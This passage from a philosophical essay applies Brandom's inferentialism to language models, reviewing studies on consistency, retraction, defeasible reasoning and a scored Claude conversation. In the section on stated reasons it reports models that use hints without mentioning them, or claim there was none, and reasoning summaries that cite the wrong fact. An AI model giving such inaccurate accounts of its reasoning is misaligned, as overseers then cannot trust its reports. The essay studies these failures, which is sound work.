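A model picks its words partly at random, so it might give different answers to the same question. The leading models now seldom do this on difficult questions with definite answers. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 77 questions from the American law school admission test five times each and gave the same answer every time to 97.4% of them. When leading models were wrong, they tended to make the same mistake all five times, which looks more like a false belief than bad luck.

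Rewording the questions makes a slightly harder test. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 76.3% to 73.7%. But average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The study therefore also counts how often a model answers every wording of a question correctly, which is closer to what we expect of someone who holds a view.

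Models have more difficulty being consistent about a claim and its opposite. Someone who gives a claim a 70% chance of being true should give it a 30% chance of being false. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) asked models for the two estimates separately. When given the evidence, a Qwen model's estimates added up to exactly 100% in 215 of 288 cases, and a Llama model's in 210. For every model, these mismatches were larger than the effect of rewording. They are also more serious on Brandom's theory, because what a claim rules out is part of its content, while rewording leaves the content unchanged.

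In a long conversation, a model also has to take account of what it has already said. Eppler and Heil, in *Towards a Pragmatical Grounding of Large Language Models*, argue that models keep no score, because their weights stay fixed while they talk. The conversation itself does remain in the model's input, but Eppler and Heil answer that a change in one concept should change others connected with it, and that reading more text doesn't adjust the model's internal structure in this way.

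They are right about the weights, but the internal states the weights produce do change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) measured such changes in a conversation about chakras. At the end, when a user asked the model to review the conversation for problems, it replied that it had been reinforcing misleading ideas. Its representations then moved part of the way back. So a model does have something that could serve as a running score. But it moves worryingly easily. A scorekeeper should change the score when there is a reason to, not merely because the tone of the conversation has changed.

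### Taking something back

Speakers are supposed to correct themselves. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) cites MacFarlane's view that a speaker must retract an assertion that turns out not to be true, and an American Bar Association rule requiring lawyers to correct false statements they have made to a court. A speaker who retracts a claim should also withdraw any conclusions that depend on it.

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a user's clarification doesn't fully correct a model's earlier assumption. For example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes that this is a board meeting. The user then explains that engineers will be discussing why a product launch failed. The assistant adds some causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a pitch to the board. In tests with two Gemini 2.5 models,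 the order of the request and the clarification affected performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and in 42.8% when it came after.

Lin and colleagues also compared how often models acknowledged a correction with how often they acted on it. In coding tasks the models acknowledged it 93.5% of the time and revised their work 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks they acknowledged it 84.0% of the time and revised 94.3% of the time. Whether a model acknowledges a correction is therefore poor evidence of whether it has acted on it. In a small experiment, an instruction to discard all earlier assumptions and start again raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5%. These models date from 2025, and one of them also did the marking, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between amending an answer and redoing it from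 the start.

The mistakes in that study were about what the user wanted, whereas *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested conclusions about facts. It used invented words so that models could not rely on anything they remembered. A conversation might begin by stating that deraws normally glow and that Kitylu is a deraw, from which it follows by default that Kitylu glows. New facts then arrive one at a time, and each may defeat the conclusion, restore it or be irrelevant. After each one, the model has to say whether the conclusion still holds and, in many conversations, whether the new fact strengthened or weakened it.

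GPT-5.1 answered correctly about the conclusion on 64.3% of the easier problems about defaults and 55.1% of the harder ones, where the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unknown". Several models correctly labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but still kept the conclusion. In Brandom's terms, they registered a challenge to their entitlement but did not update the score, which is the record of commitments and entitlements.

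Sadhu and colleagues also found that nearly all of the nine models handled facts that supported their previous answer better than facts that defeated it. They call this confirmation bias and measure it by subtracting a model's accuracy on defeating facts from its accuracy on supporting ones. But a model that always repeated its last answer would score 100 points on this measure, so some of the bias they found may come from a tendency to repeat answers rather than to favour supporting facts.

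*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) includes the task that comes closest to scorekeeping. The model sees a network of arguments and counterarguments and, after something in it changes, must say which claims have gained or lost support. This is one of twelve kinds of task, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 45.0% of the problems across all twelve, with 57.5% on the simplest group and 35.0% on the most complex. Deveci and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model, using a program to check its answers, and its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from tasks that ask for a new argument, so it is only modest evidence that training improves revision.

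All of these puzzles list every relevant fact, whereas Brandom worried about finding the relevant facts among everything a speaker knows. *ProRAC* (2025) comes closer to this worry with problems about the effects of actions. Models sometimes tracked an action's direct effects but missed its indirect ones. For example, a model might record that a box had been carried upstairs but not that the cup inside it had moved too. Still, an AI agent that works for a week on a genomics problem has to ignore nearly everything it has learned and change its plans when a result surprises it. It may do this imperfectly, but the frame problem hasn't prevented it from doing so. Brandom's pessimism now looks too strong as a prediction, even if revision is still where models most often go wrong.

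### Scoring one conversation

Muhammad, a student at York University in Canada, scored a single exchange by Brandom's rules. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered that adults should be free to choose their relationships, and that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort" but also carry risks such as dependency, so governments should regulate them rather than ban them.

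He then asked Claude to reconsider, using the stronger terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted all three as serious concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media without banning it. Finally, he stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and harm their mental health. Claude replied that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and that a ban would become easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. A scorekeeper might record the exchange like this.

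| Claim | After the first answer | After the stronger terms | If the studies are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults should be free to choose | Committed and entitled | Committed, but manipulation casts doubt on how free the choice is | Still committed, with less support for calling the choice informed |
| Companions give genuine comfort | Committed and entitled | No change | Entitlement in question |
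| Regulate, don't ban | Committed, with support from the two claims above | Committed, but in need of a better argument | Committed only if the harm is limited |

Muhammad denies that Claude revised anything, since it never said its claim about comfort was false and kept writing "if the data showed". He is right about the second answer, where the comparison with social media does little to explain why manipulation calls for regulation instead of a ban. He is less convincing about the third. Someone can consider a stipulated finding without accepting it, so Claude was right to answer conditionally. The claim about comfort may not conflict with the finding anyway, since a drink can comfort someone and still harm them in the long run.

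A later question would be a more informative test. Suppose the user shows Claude a real study with this result, Claude accepts it, and an hour later the user asks whether a lonely uncle should get an AI companion. If Claude recommends one because of the comfort it gives, it only said it had revised its view. If it mentions the study unprompted, it has applied the revision to a question that nobody had connected with the study.

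### Stated reasons and working reasons

A model may give a good reason for its answer that played no part in producing it. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that suggests one of the options, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some models used a hint but wrote that there was none. Models can also acknowledge hints more often in the reasoning they write before answering than in the answers themselves. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search that found hints acknowledged in 87.5% of the preliminary reasoning and only 28.6% of the answers.

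The long chains of inference provide an example without hints. At 22 steps, GPT-5.5 correctly said that 84 conclusions didn't follow. The researchers had changed one necessary fact in each case, but the summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning identified that fact in only 34. In 21 others, it cited a different fact as the problem, though the rules supported that fact. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort these explanations and checked only a tenth of them by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, they suggest that many of the right answers came with wrong reasons or none.

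This may not matter on Brandom's account. In MacFarlane's example, Tom could defend calling an apple ripe by saying that it was a red Winesap, even if he had judged it by smell. A model could likewise earn entitlement to a claim by giving a reason it hadn't used. GPT-5.5 fails even this standard when it blames the wrong fact, because the reason it gives is false.

Stated reasons matter more when something defeats them. If Tom learns that the apple isn't a Winesap, he should reconsider, but he probably won't if he actually went by the smell. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests for this in models by inserting an error into a model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. It argues that the role of written reasoning depends on how hard the task is. On an easy question, a model may have the answer before it writes anything, so the written steps don't affect it,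 just as people sometimes explain easy answers after the fact.

A claim can also be stronger than the reasons behind it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's notion of entitlement to describe text that calls the evidence "settled" when it isn't. Readers then treat the claim as a safe premise, and the writer never has to answer for the conclusions readers draw from it.

### What good answers can prove

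These experiments bear on whether models are competent with inferential roles. The models are highly competent at formal inference, but less competent and less consistent at revision. For an inferentialist, these results are direct evidence about understanding, because understanding a claim is largely a matter of knowing what follows from it and what would defeat it.

Searle would not accept any test score as proof that a model understands language. In his Chinese room thought experiment, the man in the room gives perfect answers but understands no Chinese. On Searle's view, a model that revised every belief correctly would only show that its rules for revision were good.

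Strict readers of Brandom have a different reason. Sambrotta holds that however sophisticated a system's behaviour is, it cannot establish that the system takes part in giving and asking for reasons, because taking part depends on normative statuses. Fenoglio argues that a model's output prompts people to keep score but that the model keeps none. On this view, the table of Claude's commitments is Muhammad's scorekeeping, not Claude's. Muhammad agrees and quotes a remark from *Making It Explicit* that no pattern of moves by a single individual could give that individual's states inferential content.

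The usual reply is that we also judge people's understanding by their behaviour alone, without inspecting their brains or normative statuses. People, too, contradict themselves, cling to their first impressions and invent reasons afterwards. Muhammad answers that human lapses happen within a practice in which others can hold the speaker to what she said. That is true, but it concerns how we treat her. If we held models to what they said in the same way and they responded, the difference would shrink.

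Searle answered in his 1980 paper that the question is what we attribute to other people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He is right that evidence for understanding is not the same as understanding, but this leaves him without a way to use the evidence. If perfect answers are no evidence of understanding in a machine, he needs some other reason to treat them as evidence in a neighbour, and the natural one is that she has a brain like his.

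A test shows more about a schoolgirl than about a language model, because she is similar to us. If she solves a hard problem, we can assume that she could solve an easier one, because we know how such abilities go together in people. We can't assume this about a model, which may lose its place in a list of simple rules even though others of its generation prove open conjectures. The standard can be the same for both, but a model has to pass more tests before we can draw the same conclusion.

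Brandom takes a position between Searle's and that of his own stricter readers. The remark about single individuals doesn't conflict with his acceptance of the Turing test, because a conversation involves at least two parties, and the other party keeps score. His version of the test is also much harder than a quiz, because the conversation has no limit on its length. The questioner can come back after a month and ask the speaker to defend what it said on the first day.
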